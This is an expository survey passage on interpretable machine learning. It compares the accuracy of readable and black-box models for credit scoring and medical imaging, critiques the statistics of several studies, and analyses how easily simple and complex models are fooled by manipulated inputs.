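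Including pairs of variables improves a model's accuracy but makes it harder to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair graphs of the explainable boosting machine are often too irregular for practitioners to compare with expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each pair graph to a single smooth hill, which may be steeper on one side. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and approached the accuracy of those with unrestricted pairs. So even among readable models, the most accurate may not be the easiest for an auditor to check.

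### Boosted trees, neural networks and foundation models

On tabular data, the strongest black box is often not a deep network. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, note that standard neural networks have lagged behind boosted trees on such data, and that developers have needed specialised designs to catch up. Their own design, XNNTab, is an attempt to make a neural network readable. It works as follows:

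1. An ordinary neural network learns to predict the outcome.
2. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, translates the activity of the first network's last hidden layer into a longer list of features, of which only some are active for any one person.
3. A rule-learning program looks for a short rule that describes the people who activate each feature most strongly.
4. The model's output is a weighted sum of the active features, so a reader can see how much each one contributed.

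Elhadri and colleagues compared XNNTab with standard models on seven data sets, scoring each model by macro F1. For each class, this measure combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's true members that the model finds. It then averages over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A perfect model scores 1. Five of the seven data sets are enough to show the pattern.

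| Data set | Records | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit applicants | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Bank customers who leave | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| Phases of hand gestures | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 |
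| Types of forest cover | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 |

On the credit data, logistic regression trails XGBoost by 0.015 and slightly outperforms the neural network. It performs very poorly on hand gestures and forest cover. XNNTab stays close to XGBoost except on forest cover, where it is 0.064 behind. The comparison omits the explainable boosting machine, the method that did best in the ranking by Billa and colleagues.

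Plain accuracy can hide a gap between models. Most of the bank customers stay, so a model can be right about 80% of the time while finding few of those who leave. Macro F1 exposes this failure. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, an earlier paper by Elhadri and colleagues, also reports accuracy for these customers, and the difference looks modest, at 80.8% for logistic regression and 86.1% for XGBoost. Accuracy can mislead in the same way in any screening where true cases are rare.

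It is debatable whether XNNTab's scores should count as results for readable models. An average decision on the credit data involves 19 active features, each with a rule of about three conditions, so a loan officer would have to read more than 50 conditions. The rules are also incomplete. On the income data, one feature is strongly active for 978 people, but its rule (female, aged 18 or under, working at most 24 hours a week) covers only 236 of them. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and that some features have none. XNNTab therefore falls between an interpretable model and an explained black box, because the weights in its final sum are exact but the rules only approximate the features being weighted.

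Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative to interpretable models. The best known, TabPFN, is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on a very large number of artificial tables. A lender would give it past applications with their outcomes, along with a new application, and it would output a probability for the new one without further training. This is attractive for small tables, where an ordinary network has too few records to learn from. TabPFN-2.5 came out in 2025, the same year as TabArena, a public benchmark whose maintainers add new models as they appear.

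Neither Chen and colleagues nor Elhadri and colleagues compared their models with a foundation model, so the accuracy gaps they reported may understate how much accuracy a lender now gives up by choosing a readable model. Foundation models are also harder to audit than ordinary networks, because each output depends on both the network's weights and all the past records the lender supplied. Like every other model, they have no information about events that happen after the application, and advance training cannot provide it.

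### Why noise narrows the gap

The Rashomon-set argument, which Rudin developed with Lesia Semenova and other co-authors, starts from this limit. Noisy outcomes make many models nearly equal in accuracy, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose the best possible model predicts the more likely outcome for each applicant, and that this outcome occurs with probability q. A simpler model makes the same prediction for most applicants. When the two disagree, the best model is wrong with probability 1 − q and the simple one with probability q. Each disagreement therefore costs the simple model q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, additional errors on average:

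extra error rate = share of applicants on whom the models disagree × (2q − 1)

Suppose the simple model and the best model disagree on 5% of applicants, and let q be the probability that the best model is right about them. If the file fully determines the outcome, q is 1 and the simple model's error rate is five percentage points higher. If q is 0.6, it is only one point higher. Disagreements also tend to involve borderline applicants, for whom q is close to 0.5 and a different prediction adds almost nothing to the expected error rate. A lender who considers one point negligible would then include the simple model in the Rashomon set, along with many others that each disagree with the best model on a different 5% of applicants.

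The calculation assumes that a simple model agrees with the best one on 95% of applicants. This is reasonable when risk rises steadily with debt and falls steadily with length of credit history, since a scorecard with enough steps can follow such curves closely. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and co-authors, says it might seem "absolutely magical" that simple and accurate models exist for so many real data sets. The calculation makes this less mysterious, at least where outcomes are noisy.

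The evidence is consistent with the argument but does not prove it. Billa and colleagues found that readable classifiers performed more alike on noisier data, but this finding does not cover black-box models. In the results from Elhadri and colleagues, logistic regression was nearly as accurate as the complex models on credit data, where much of the outcome depends on later events. It performed poorly on forest cover, where terrain and soil largely determine the cover type. But the forest data set is also 581 times larger, which gives complex models more to learn from. Its task also has more than two classes, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these three differences.

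The argument fails for tasks where the input settles the answer, and also when features matter only in complicated combinations that no short model can imitate. It can also fail for a lender whose data improve. Some of the noise in a credit file comes from facts the file leaves out, so if the lender adds a record of every bank transaction, q rises and each disagreement reduces accuracy more.

Rare outcomes cause the same problem here as for optimal trees. If 5% of applicants default and nobody's risk exceeds 50%, the most accurate yes-or-no prediction is that everyone will repay, which is useless for screening. A Rashomon set is then informative only if its measure of error depends on the predicted probabilities or the ranking, as the logistic loss does.

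Models with equal error rates can also reject different people, and an applicant whom one model rejects and another accepts has some reason to call the decision arbitrary. But this variety can be useful to developers. Donnelly (2026), in *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery*, proposes searching for models that are about as accurate as a faulty one but avoid its bad reasoning. For example, a hospital whose model treats asthma as lowering a patient's risk could look for one that does not.

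### What a small gap is worth

A difference that looks negligible in a benchmark can matter to a large lender. Suppose 100,000 people apply for loans and 5% of them would default. A model with a sensitivity of 0.60 catches 3,000 of the 5,000 defaulters, and one with a sensitivity of 0.62 catches 3,100. If both models have the same specificity, they wrongly refuse the same number of good applicants. At a loss of €5,000 per default, the second model would therefore save the lender €500,000, or €5 per application.

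This is a gap of about 0.01 in AUC. If the scores of defaulters and other applicants follow bell curves of equal width, raising the AUC from 0.80 to 0.81 increases sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.62 at a specificity of about 0.83. The lender could instead keep sensitivity at 0.60 and accept about 1,200 more good applicants.

Many benchmarks are too small to detect a gap of this size. The standard error of a measured sensitivity of 0.60 is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), where n is the number of defaulters in the test set. With 50 defaulters it is 0.07, more than three times the gap, and with 5,000 it is 0.007. Testing both models on the same applicants makes the comparison more precise, but a test on 1,000 German applicants can still show "no significant difference" when the difference would be worth half a million euros to a large bank. Such a bank has enough repayment records to measure the gap on its own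 data.

A hospital can count missed patients in the same way, provided that its staff act on the alerts.

The accuracy gap should be measured against an interpretable model that someone has tried hard to improve. In the FICO data, preparing the features raised the AUC of logistic regression from 0.771 to 0.801. By the same bell-curve calculation, the improved model would catch nearly 300 more defaulters among the 100,000 applicants, about three times the gain from the hypothetical switch to a better model.

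## Can an interpretable model read medical images as well as a deep network?

Interpretable image models perform nearly as well as ordinary deep networks on several medical tasks, but they often rank patients slightly less accurately. In studies of diabetic eye disease and breast cancer risk, the interpretable model's AUC was 0.03 to 0.05 lower. These models are only partly interpretable, because each contains a deep network that people cannot interpret.

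A scorecard fails on images because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. A retinal photograph of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours consists of 786,432 numbers. The pixel in row 200, column 300 may show a blood vessel in one patient and a small bleed in the next, and a slight movement of the camera changes most of the values. A deep network avoids this problem by applying the same small filters at every position, so it can detect a red dot anywhere in the photograph. Later layers combine dots and edges into larger patterns, and after a few layers a person can no longer interpret the numbers.

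Interpretable image networks still use deep layers, and only their last steps are readable. The deep layers produce intermediate results, such as a value for each part of the image or a score for each named finding, and a simple calculation turns them into the output. A doctor can check that calculation exactly, but has to look at the image to judge whether the intermediate results are right.

### Summing evidence from small patches

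Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, tested a patch network called the sparse BagNet on retinal photographs. A prediction takes four steps:

1. The network divides the photograph into overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels, spaced eight pixels apart. Each patch covers about 0.4% of the image.
2. The same deep layers process every patch separately and give it a value for the evidence of disease.
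3. The values form a map of the photograph.
4. The network averages the map and converts the average into a probability.

Training minimises this sum:

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values in the evidence maps)

The second part is a sparsity penalty, which discourages unnecessary evidence much as RiskSLIM's penalty discourages unnecessary features, so the finished map highlights only a few spots. A larger λ gives a cleaner map but eventually makes the predictions worse, so Djoumessi and colleagues tested different values on separate images and chose a compromise.

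Since the output depends only on the average, the map shows exactly how much each patch contributed, but the doctor has to look at the patch to work out what the network detected there. The design can't recognise a pattern wider than 33 pixels, and averaging discards the arrangement of the patches. These limits matter little in early diabetic retinopathy, whose typical signs are small bleeds and microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels). Djoumessi and colleagues warn that the maps may be less useful in advanced disease, when damage covers large parts of the retina.

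*A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) combines a BagNet with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image. This removes the limit on patch size but weakens the guarantee that each value in the evidence map depends only on its own patch. The model's attention maps, which show the regions the transformer draws on, correlated strongly with its evidence maps. This is reassuring, but the original BagNet needs no such check because its design keeps the patches separate.

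### The diabetic retinopathy study

Djoumessi and colleagues trained the sparse BagNet on 34,350 photographs from a Californian screening programme. For comparison, they trained ResNet-50, a standard black-box network, in the same way. Both had to separate healthy eyes from eyes with any diabetic retinopathy, including the mild stage. This stage usually causes no symptoms and is hard for experienced ophthalmologists to detect.

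On 6,956 test photographs from the same programme, the BagNet classified 90.6% correctly and ResNet-50 91.4%. The BagNet had lower sensitivity (70.9% compared with 76.5%) but higher specificity (97.7% compared with 96.7%), so it missed about 103 more of the 1,838 diseased eyes and raised about 51 fewer false alarms. A different threshold would change this balance, but ResNet-50 also had the higher AUC. The researchers then tested both networks on ten outside data sets without retraining them.

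| Test set | Images | AUC, sparse BagNet | AUC, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (same source as training) | 6,956 | 0.904 | 0.935 |
| DDR, China | 12,513 | 0.926 | 0.963 |
| APTOS, India | 3,662 | 0.995 | 0.972 |
| FGA-DR, UAE | 1,841 | 0.789 | 0.816 |
| Messidor-2, France | 1,744 | 0.876 | 0.925 |
| Messidor-1, France | 1,200 | 0.943 | 0.954 |
| FCM-UNA, Paraguay | 757 | 0.936 | 0.967 |
| IDRiD, India | 512 | 0.879 | 0.864 |
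| DR2, Brazil | 445 | 0.922 | 0.866 |
| E-Ophtha, France | 434 | 0.944 | 0.972 |
| DIARETDB1, Finland | 89 | 0.931 | 0.811 |

Djoumessi and colleagues call the BagNet's performance comparable to ResNet-50's. That is fair for accuracy, since each network was more accurate on five of the ten outside sets, but generous for ranking. ResNet-50 had the higher AUC on six outside sets, including the largest, and on the Californian photographs the two confidence intervals do not overlap. The average AUC over the ten sets is 0.914 for the BagNet and 0.911 for ResNet-50, but the BagNet's lead depends on the Finnish set, which has only five healthy images. Without that set, the averages are 0.912 for the BagNet and 0.922 for ResNet-50.

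Some of the confidence intervals are clearly wrong. For E-Ophtha, the paper gives the BagNet an AUC of 0.944 with an interval of 0.838 to 0.913, which does not contain that value. Nearly all the E-Ophtha intervals match those for IDRiD, so they were probably copied by mistake.

The BagNet's evidence maps pointed to lesions much more accurately than post-hoc maps did. Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions on 65 photographs, and the researchers drew boxes around the patches with the most evidence. About 95% of the BagNet's boxes contained a marked lesion (the paper gives both 0.960 and 0.941), compared with 66% for guided backpropagation, a post-hoc method that traces ResNet-50's output back to the pixels. On the five outside datasets with marked lesions, the share was between 66% and 97% for the BagNet and between 0% and 34% for guided backpropagation. The BagNet's boxes were less reliable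 in mild disease, with 78% containing a lesion, than in moderate disease, with 97%. The researchers did not measure how many lesions the boxes missed, so a region outside the boxes is not necessarily healthy.

They also asked six ophthalmologists to judge photographs in three ways: without help, with the network's prediction and confidence, and with the prediction, confidence and up to 12 boxes. Each task used 60 photographs (20 healthy, 20 with mild disease and 20 with moderate disease), chosen so that the network was right on exactly 75%.

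| | Alone | With AI | With AI and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Seconds per image | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

Working alone, the ophthalmologists scored below the 67% they would have achieved by calling every photograph diseased. With the network's prediction, their accuracy rose to about the network's own 75%.

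The boxes clearly affected speed, but their effect on accuracy is uncertain. They added 2.8 percentage points overall and 11.6 points for mild disease. The gain for mild disease is large enough to matter, but with so few judgements a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.13). The paper concludes that explanations were most effective for difficult decisions, because only the version with boxes was significantly better than working alone. But that comparison includes the effect of the prediction as well, so it cannot show what the boxes contributed.

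When the network was wrong, the researchers detected no effect on the ophthalmologists' accuracy, and they conclude that its errors did no harm. The study was too small to support this conclusion. Each task included 15 photographs that the network had misclassified, which gives 90 judgements from six readers. Even if these were all independent, the margin of error on a difference between two tasks would be about 15 percentage points, so a ten-point drop in accuracy could have gone undetected. Three of the six readers also co-wrote the paper.

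### Comparing an image with earlier cases

Doctors often justify a diagnosis by pointing to a similar case. A prototype network makes its predictions from such comparisons. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) built one for mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). Given a mass that a radiologist has already found, it classifies the margin, or edge, as sharp, indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards). A sharp margin suggests a harmless mass, while a spiculated margin suggests cancer.

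1. Deep layers turn the image of the mass into a 14-by-14 grid, with 512 numbers in each cell.
2. The network compares every cell with 11 prototypes. Each prototype is the set of 512 numbers from one cell of a training image, so a radiologist can look at the original.
3. It converts the distance between a cell and a prototype into a similarity score, and averages the nine highest scores for each prototype.
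4. A weighted sum of the 11 averages gives a score for each type of margin.
5. A second weighted sum turns the margin scores into a probability of cancer. The weights are −16 for a sharp margin, −10 for an indistinct one and +6 for a spiculated one.

Barnett and colleagues first tried ProtoPNet, an existing prototype network that worked well on photographs of birds. It seemed accurate on mammograms too, but the team could see from its readable structure that its prototypes often responded to tissue outside the mass. A radiologist therefore marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and the team added a penalty for responding anywhere else. With this and other changes, the share of the most strongly highlighted area that lay within the mass rose from 51% to 94%.

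The new model's AUC for margin type was 0.951, compared with 0.947 for VGG-16, the black-box network that supplied its deep layers. For cancer, its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for VGG-16 and 0.91 for radiologists' own estimates. The test sets had only 78 and 75 images, too few to tell the two models apart. The team excluded 620 of the 1,136 masses, mostly because other tissue obscured their margins, so the model does not cover many of the masses that radiologists see. Even a correct probability might not change a patient's treatment, since doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer exceeds 2%.

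A deeper problem is that two patches the network scores as similar may not look alike to a doctor. The network measures similarity as the distance between two lists of 512 numbers, one for each patch. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that specially crafted noise, or the faint artefacts of JPEG compression, could distort ProtoPNet's comparisons. A radiologist can see which earlier case the network matched, but not which property of the image produced the match.

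*This actually looks like that* (2024) reduces one source of confusion by combining prototypes with a BagNet. In most deep networks, the numbers in one cell depend on an area much larger than the patch shown. In the BagNet, they depend only on a 33-by-33-pixel patch, so the doctor sees everything used in the comparison. With ten prototypes, the model performed about as well as ResNet-50 at detecting drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, on cross-sectional eye scans.

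A prototype network can classify images accurately and still highlight the wrong place. *GRAPE* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.900 for a prototype network on chest X-rays from a tuberculosis data set, but the strongest point of its map fell inside the marked area in only 17 of 207 cases. When the researchers replaced its deep layers with layers already trained on chest X-rays, the number of hits rose to 29 and the F1 fell to 0.826. The figures are rough because the researchers trained each version once, did not retune the second, and used maps only seven cells wide. Still, the results suggest that a developer who selects a model by accuracy alone may get worse explanations.

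### Predicting named findings first

In a concept bottleneck, one network predicts findings that doctors already have names for, such as bleeds or fatty deposits, and a second model predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. If a doctor sees that the first network has mistaken a speck of dust for a bleed, she can correct the finding and recalculate the diagnosis. Likewise, the last step of IAIA-BL predicts cancer only from the margin scores.

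Someone has to label the findings in the training images, which is expensive, and a finding missing from the list cannot contribute to the diagnosis. The more serious weakness is leakage, where a finding's score carries information unrelated to the finding.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a simple experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues. A network scores a handwritten digit on two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", and a second model uses only those scores to classify the digit as odd or even. If the scores were plain yes-or-no answers and all ten digits were equally common, no model could be right more than 60% of the time, because it would have to guess for the other eight digits. But the network outputs scores such as 0.02 or 0.11, and an 8 may get a slightly higher score for "3" than a 6 does. The second model can use these small differences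 to identify the digit.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage with the inequality

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true finding, Ĉ is the network's score for it, and Y is the diagnosis. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage means that the score reveals more about the diagnosis than the finding itself could. A score can also leak information about other findings.

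Suppose a hospital photographs its sickest patients with one camera, and the score for bleeds is slightly higher on images from that camera. The diagnosis will look more accurate, but a doctor who reads the score will not know that it partly reflects the camera. If she corrects the score to zero, she also removes the information about the camera, and the diagnosis may change more than it should. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) warns that a model that leaks information in this way may be unsafe for clinical decisions.

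Barnett and colleagues trained the last step of IAIA-BL separately, so that the cancer labels could not influence the margin scores. This closes one route for leakage, but Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage even when the two stages were trained one after the other. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a stricter remedy, which is to round every score to yes or no before the second stage. Rounding removes most of the room for hidden information, but it also removes uncertainty, such as a 50% chance that a spot is a bleed. Other designs, which give each concept a longer list of numbers, often match the accuracy of black boxes but tend to leak more. A concept bottleneck that performs as well as a black box therefore needs a check for leakage before anyone attributes its accuracy to the named findings.

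### Breast cancer risk from left–right differences

Some of the best evidence on how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable comes from breast cancer screening. Mirai is a deep network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from four mammograms, two of each breast. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even for examinations that showed lesions needing attention, so it evidently relied on differences between the two breasts.

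The team built a simpler model, AsymMirai, based on this discovery. It keeps Mirai's first deep layers, compares their output for matching places in the left and right breasts, and finds the small window with the largest difference. It does this for both viewing angles and averages the two differences to get the risk score. A radiologist can see the windows on the mammogram.

| Risk within | Patients | AUC, AsymMirai | AUC, Mirai |
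|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Donnelly and colleagues say that the models performed similarly, noting that their confidence intervals overlap. But both models scored the same patients, and the difference was significant for every period in the paper's direct tests (p = 0.002 or less). The loss was also larger for African American women than for white women at all five yearly horizons (0.09 compared with 0.05 for one-year risk). These subgroup estimates are imprecise, but a hospital that switched to the readable model would need to check them. Both models did worse for African American women, and Mirai's training data included few of them.

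In return, AsymMirai's errors are easier to recognise. In one patient who did not develop cancer, the window had landed on a difference caused by poor positioning of the breast. Mirai also overestimated her risk, but nobody could tell why from its score. However, the correlation between the two models' scores is about 0.7, so AsymMirai accounts for only roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores.

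The windows may also offer a new way to judge when a prediction is reliable. In 183 patients whose window stayed in nearly the same place between screenings, AsymMirai's AUC for three-year risk was 0.92. This needs confirmation, because the researchers chose the cut-off for "nearly the same place" from the same data, and only five of the 549 women in the wider group developed cancer (0.9%, compared with 2.6% in the full data set). *VMRA-MaR* (2025) uses the same cut-off in a model of repeated screenings, but raises the risk score when the window stays in place. A stable difference may be a growing lesion or normal anatomy, and five cancers are too few to determine which is more common.

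### Comparisons with foundation models

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, so an interpretable model that matches it may not match newer deep networks. The newer alternative is a foundation model trained on images and then adapted to particular tasks.

An older network may still be an adequate baseline for eye disease. *Are Traditional Deep Learning Model Approaches as Effective as a Retinal-Specific Foundation Model* (2025) compared RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images, with ResNet-50 and two newer general-purpose networks. When trained on all the available data, the general-purpose networks detected eye diseases about as well as RETFound. RETFound was better at detecting diseases elsewhere in the body from retinal images, particularly when there were few training examples. Djoumessi and colleagues had tens of thousands of labelled photographs of an eye disease, so a foundation model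 might not have widened the gap much. Confirming this would require a direct comparison on early retinopathy.

Developers can also build the interpretable final steps on top of a foundation model. Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-FM*, trained one on 821,326 mammograms and used it to rebuild both Mirai and AsymMirai. The new AsymMirai still compares the left and right breasts, but its deep layers have learned to match mammograms with radiologists' reports, so it can also find the report sentence that best fits a highlighted region. It learned partly by imitating Mirai's risk scores, so it may have inherited some of Mirai's errors.

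The broadest recent comparison, *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026), covers skin photographs, blood cells, bone marrow and chest X-rays. It added a type of concept bottleneck to DINOv3, a foundation model trained on ordinary photographs, without changing DINOv3. The resulting model matched the best published specialised models on skin and on one set of blood cells, and beat them on bone marrow. On chest X-rays, the specialised models scored 1.0 to 3.1 points higher in AUC (on a scale of 100), helped by X-ray training or sharper images. The published results come from different test procedures, so small differences in either direction mean little.

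DDxBasis finds 144 concepts without labels and groups them into scales, each of which contrasts two groups of diagnoses. The scales' contributions add up exactly to the model's output. Where existing labels are not enough to name the scales, a separate model that links images to text supplies the names, which can be wrong even when the contributions are exact. The exact sum is useful even without reliable names. Huang and colleagues added a shortcut to the training images, a feature that predicted the label but was unrelated to the disease. The shortcut ended up on a single scale, and removing that scale raised accuracy by about 20 points on images where the shortcut was misleading.

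## Are simple models harder to fool by deliberate changes to the input?

People can alter only the inputs they control. A loan applicant can overstate her income on the form, and that one false figure may improve several features. If she earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,000 a month on her debts, her debt-to-income ratio is 20%. If she claims to earn $6,000, the ratio falls to 16.7%, so both her income and her ratio look better. She cannot delete the late payments in her credit file, because her creditors reported them.

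In hospitals, someone other than the patient often has the motive to change a model's input. Many risk models use billing codes, and the staff who choose them may be able to justify several codes for the same visit, some of which pay more than others. A clinic paid for each treatment could also profit from altering a scan so that a network grades it as diseased. Doing so requires access to the image file before it reaches the network, which few patients have. A specialist who looked at the altered scan would probably see a healthy eye and question the grade, whereas an overstated income looks no different from an accurate one.

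Simple models are not reliably harder to fool than deep ones. How far someone can shift a score depends on which inputs they can change and how strongly the model responds to them, and a simple model may respond strongly to an input that is easy to fake. But a lender with a simple model can calculate exactly how far someone could shift the score.

### How far a weighted sum can move

Suppose a risk score is a weighted sum of features, and an applicant can change each feature by at most ε in either direction. She lowers the score by reducing every feature with a positive weight and raising every feature with a negative one. If she changes them all by the full amount, the effects add up:

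largest change in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + …)

If a model has weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3, the absolute weights add up to 1.6. An applicant whose score is 0.4 above the refusal threshold can't get below it until ε reaches 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. If the model instead has 100 features with weights of 0.05, the sum is 5 and an ε of 0.08 is enough. The second model needs a smaller ε because it has many more weights, even though each is much smaller. A person could read either model, so readability does not explain the difference.

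The order reverses if the applicant can change only one feature. In the three-feature model, she has to change the most heavily weighted feature by 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. In the 100-feature model, she would have to change one feature by 8, which is impossible if features run from 0 to 1. A model with few features is therefore easier to fool with one large false value, though harder to fool with many small changes. Most loan applicants are limited to changing one or a few features, since they control few of the facts in their file.

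Attacks on images are the extreme case of many small changes adding up. The retinal photograph described earlier has 786,432 values. If each had a weight of 0.001, the weights would add up to 786, and an ε of 0.0005 would move the score by 0.4. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), this ε is about an eighth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. An attacker could get the same effect by changing one value in eight by a full step, which nobody would see.

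For small enough changes to its input, a deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum. The weight on each pixel is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to that pixel. The large number of inputs is therefore one reason invisible changes can fool image networks, and a linear model that worked on raw pixels would have the same weakness.

### Jumps at a cut-off

The output of a scorecard or tree changes in steps, so a small change to an input can have a large effect. Suppose the invented scorecard from earlier gives 26 points to applicants who use less than 30% of their credit limit and 15 points to those just above. An applicant at 31% with a total of 550 misses the bank's cut-off of 560. If she repays enough to reach 29%, her total rises to 561 and she gets the loan. A change of two percentage points in credit use has added 11 points, which multiplies her estimated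 odds of repayment by almost 1.5. If the scorecard instead spread the 26 points evenly along a straight line from 0% to 100%, her total would have risen by half a point.

Within a range, though, a stepped model's score doesn't change. If one range runs from 50% to 70%, an applicant who moves from 65% to 55% gains nothing. Steps concentrate the model's sensitivity at a few cut-offs. This is harmless when people don't know where the cut-offs are or can't reach them, but it gives everyone else a strong incentive to get just past the next one.

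Ordinary tree training ignores this risk, because it counts errors on the recorded values. Robust training counts the errors that would remain after applicants near a cut-off had moved to the side that suits them. Suppose a lender has to choose between two questions for the first split:

| Question | Errors on honest records | Defaulters who could cross the cut-off | Errors in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
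| Stated income over $40,000? | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Credit history over five years? | 18 | 4 | 22 |

Ordinary training would select income and robust training would select credit history. When every applicant is honest, the robust model makes eight more errors, so robust training makes sense only if a good number of applicants cheat.

### Calculating the worst case

A single tree is easy to check exhaustively. For a given applicant and ε, a program goes through the leaves, keeps those she could reach, and reports the one with the lowest predicted risk. If even that leaf leads to refusal, no permitted change can get her the loan. An additive model without pairwise terms is almost as easy to check, because the program can find the lowest point of each curve within reach of her values and add up the risk contributions at those points. Pairwise terms make the search harder, since one feature may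 appear in several terms, and the value best for her in one may be bad in another.

Calculating the worst case becomes much harder when many trees contribute to one score. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Many combinations are impossible because their conditions conflict, but for large models a program can often compute only a bound on the worst case. Deep networks pose the same problem, and exact answers are usually practical only for small networks.

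*On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) uses this kind of search to compare a model with a simpler reference model that people already trust. It looks for the largest disagreement between the two within a chosen distance of the data. In its test on US consumer loans, the reference model was a tree with eight leaves. The paper examines how the largest disagreement for a logistic regression depends on that distance and on the sum of the absolute weights, the same two quantities as in the formula above. A large disagreement shows an auditor which inputs to examine, but it is not necessarily a fault, since the newer model may be the better one.

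### Attacks on credit models

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that predicted which borrowers would repay: a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers, and a transformer adapted to tabular data. The data came from nearly 400,000 loans made through Lending Club, a US platform that connected borrowers with private lenders.

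The researchers allowed changes only to facts an applicant might influence: income, debt-to-income ratio, credit card balance, share of the credit limit in use, the stated purpose of the loan, and ZIP code. They rescaled the numerical features to run from 0 to 1 and set ε to 0.1. The amount by which the attack could overstate income depends on the highest income in the data, and the researchers do not report where they cut off implausible values. If the highest income after the cutoff was $250,000, the attack could add $25,000.

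They tested four kinds of change. A one-step gradient attack moves each feature by the full 0.1 in the direction that makes a defaulter look safer, and a 40-step version recalculates the gradient at each step. DeepFool has no fixed limit on the size of the change and searches for the smallest one that would reverse the decision. The fourth kind, random corruption, pushes some values to their extremes and swaps some categories without aiming at any result. They then repeated the experiment on a smaller set of loans from Prosper, another US platform.

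| Data and model | AUC, unaltered | One-step gradient attack | DeepFool | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| Lending Club, neural network | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| Lending Club, transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| Prosper, logistic regression | 0.702 | 0.666 | 0.635 | 0.700 |
| Prosper, neural network | 0.698 | 0.588 | 0.545 | 0.690 |
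| Prosper, transformer | 0.711 | 0.643 | 0.638 | 0.708 |

On the Lending Club data, the gradient attack hurt the simple model, a logistic regression, the most. Its AUC fell by 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the transformer and 0.028 for the neural network. The logistic regression flagged 75.8% of defaulters before the attack and 65.0% after it, so it missed about 1,300 more of the roughly 12,300 defaulters in each test set. The neural network missed about 900 more. The transformer did worst against DeepFool, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers averaged over further rounds of testing, with all three models at an AUC of 0.872 or 0.873.

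On the Prosper data, the logistic regression was the most robust model. Its AUC fell by 0.036 under the gradient attack, compared with 0.110 for the neural network. Under the DeepFool attack, the neural network performed barely better than chance. The logistic regression's advantage over the transformer is less certain, because each test set had only about 3,900 loans and the results varied between test sets.

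The 40-step attack did no more damage to the logistic regression than the one-step attack, to three decimal places. This is expected because the slopes of a weighted sum never change, so the first step is already the worst one allowed. The extra steps also made almost no difference to the neural network and the transformer. Within the range of the attack, these models evidently responded to the alterable features much as a weighted sum would, which may be why model complexity mattered so little on the Lending Club data.

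It mattered more which features an attacker could change. In a preliminary test, apparently on the neural network, Niewzwaag and colleagues let the gradient attack alter every feature by 0.1. The AUC fell from about 0.90 to 0.78, but only to 0.87 when the attack was limited to features an applicant could influence. A lender can therefore protect itself considerably by relying on facts from outside the application form, whatever type of model it uses.

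### When an attack improves the predictions

Adversarial training, a common defence, adds altered records labelled with their true outcomes to the training data, so that the model learns not to be misled by them. Niewzwaag and colleagues replaced a fifth of the training data with such records. Afterwards, the transformer reached an AUC of up to 0.98 on attacked Lending Club records, compared with 0.905 on unaltered ones. The attacks therefore made defaulters easier to spot, which is the opposite of what a successful attack should do.

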